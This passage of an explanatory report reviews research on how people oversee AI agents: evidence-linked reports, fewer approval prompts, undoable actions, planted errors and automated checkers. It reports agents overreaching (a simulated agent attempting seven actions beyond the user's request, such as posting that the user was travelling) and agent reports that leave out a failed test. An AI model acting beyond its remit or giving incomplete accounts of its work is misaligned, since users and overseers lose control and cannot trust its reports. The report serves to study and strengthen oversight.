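In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. Extra reviewers may also fail to notice when an agent's report leaves out a failed test. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the study doesn't show how much time people would need to sort through the extra warnings. It also did not test whether second opinions help people decide what to accept.

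### Methods for agents that act

Users have to judge an agent's actions and reports as well as its answers. Researchers have tested some methods for doing this far more than others.

| Method | What it changes | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reports linked to evidence | How easily people can check a claim | Small studies with users of web agents; only demonstrations or tests on records for some other tools |
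| Fewer approvals | Which actions interrupt the user | A simulated day with 113 people |
| Reversible actions | How much harm an error does | Tests on software and recorded actions, without users |
| Planted errors | How much people know about what reviewers miss | Measurement of human and AI reviewers, but little evidence on training |

### Explanations and reports linked to evidence

An explanation can make a wrong result more convincing if it shows only that the agent had a sensible plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants worked with the agent and could read its account of each step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

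The second study compared ways to summarise an agent's finished work. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65 per cent of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements with the evidence for each. The tasks were unevenly divided between the designs, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price.

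In the third study, the researchers tested a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. People using it took 230 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 per cent compared with 73. But people who missed an error were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. A green tick showed only that the agent judged it had met a requirement, so the tick could be wrong.

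*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports similar results with a tool that opens the live web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. A user could see, for example, that the agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and correct the search on the same page.

In a test with 14 people, those who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 without it. Accuracy was 82 per cent with the tool and 75 without, but the difference was not significant. When the agent was wrong, people using the tool submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

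Both studies were too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Faster checks are valuable anyway, because people can do more of them in the same time. But if people feel surer without catching more errors, they may stop checking too soon.

Other tools link an agent's claims to its logs. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) connects each conclusion to the commands, files and checks behind it, and demonstrates this on two sessions. An AI model draws the connections, so they may be wrong, but a reviewer can still open the original records. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) specifies the evidence needed for each kind of claim about an agent's performance, so that software can withhold a verdict if any is missing. Its tests used 1,392 old records and 30 new transactions, but did not involve users.

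Links to test results are only as useful as the tests. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers readily identified faulty code when it failed a test, but if the tests miss a defect, a report that links "all tests passed" to a genuine log gives no sign of it.

### Fewer approvals with more at stake

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, agents could ask only about important actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives some evidence on whether this makes people more careful. In its simulated day, the agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

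| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules allowed, blocked or referred actions | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model filtered the prompts well, referring all seven overreaching actions to participants. But participants did not block more overreach when they had fewer prompts to review. They spent only about two minutes making decisions in the whole session, too little to tire them as much as hundreds of prompts might, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

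Some approvals may also have been sensible. Of the people who decided on every action, 88 per cent let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Both actions counted as overreach in the experiment.

A system that refers only uncertain cases to people also has to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems with almost the same accuracy when working alone. For each to reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much human review a system will need.

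### Actions that people can undo

Being able to undo an agent's actions limits the harm from errors, though it doesn't make them less likely. In the earlier example of an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time, a two-minute check saves 2.4 minutes on average if a missed error wastes an hour. If the user can undo the error in five minutes, the check saves only 12 seconds, so it is no longer worth doing. Undo works only if somebody notices the error in time, so it won't help with a wrong figure that everyone believes.

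An undo command may also leave some of the harm in place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file doesn't withdraw a version the agent has already published. It proposes more evidence and independent review before the agent takes actions that are harder to repair.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting an agent's actions before it takes them, by whether people could restore the earlier state exactly, compensate for the effects, recover with difficulty, or not recover at all. When the researchers replayed recorded actions, one version of this approach covered more of the risky cases but asked for approval of harmless ones slightly more often. The paper does not establish that the system reduces harm in real use.

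Few systems help much with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 described any way to roll back a change. Ways to reverse effects outside the system, such as payments, were rarer still.

### Planted errors

An employer can't directly count the errors a reviewer misses, but can estimate the number by planting known errors. Suppose an employer plants 20 errors in a month of agents' work, and a reviewer catches 12 of them along with six real ones. The reviewer's catch rate is about 60 per cent, so there were probably about ten real errors, four of which the reviewer missed.

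This estimate assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Twenty is also a small sample, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. Someone must remove every planted error before the work goes out, and reviewers lose time on faults the manager created.

Researchers have already measured people this way. Anthropic, for example, showed testers a dangerous command. Litvak used planted errors to measure AI reviewers, though it is unknown how closely those errors resemble the ones in real papers. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for using agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing.

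*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for such tests. A person works out the answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one error and compares how well reviewers do with and without an explicit instruction to look for errors. Repeating this with quick feedback might train people to check better, and regular planted errors might keep them alert when real ones are rare. Both effects are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either from people who supervise agents.

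### Whether software should do the checking

The case for automated checking is that people cannot stay vigilant through thousands of harmless actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people also gradually lose the skills that supervision requires. Expertise doesn't solve this problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which a lawyer unknowingly cited invented precedents and the trial court relied on them in its order. It also cites clinical summaries with invented content in 1.47 per cent of cases, rare enough for a reader to stop expecting it.

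Automatic checks don't get tired, and in Anthropic's test one blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But *Flow-by-Flow* points out that someone must then establish that the AI's judgement is correct. A checker built on the same model as the agent may miss the errors the agent tends to make.

People therefore still need well-founded trust in the checker as well as the agent. Establishing trust in the checker is probably easier than staying alert to every action the agent takes. A team can run the checker on a thousand planted errors, count its misses and false alarms, and repeat the test after each update. Good results give people a reason to rely on the checker for those kinds of error, but not for kinds that nobody thought to plant.

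People also need to check some of the work that the checker passes. As *Beyond accuracy* notes, human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and if a checker forwards only suspicious cases, reviewers don't see the errors it misses. They can find some of these errors by carefully examining a random sample of passed work. If they find no errors in 50 passed reports, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, they would need to examine about 300 reports without finding an error.
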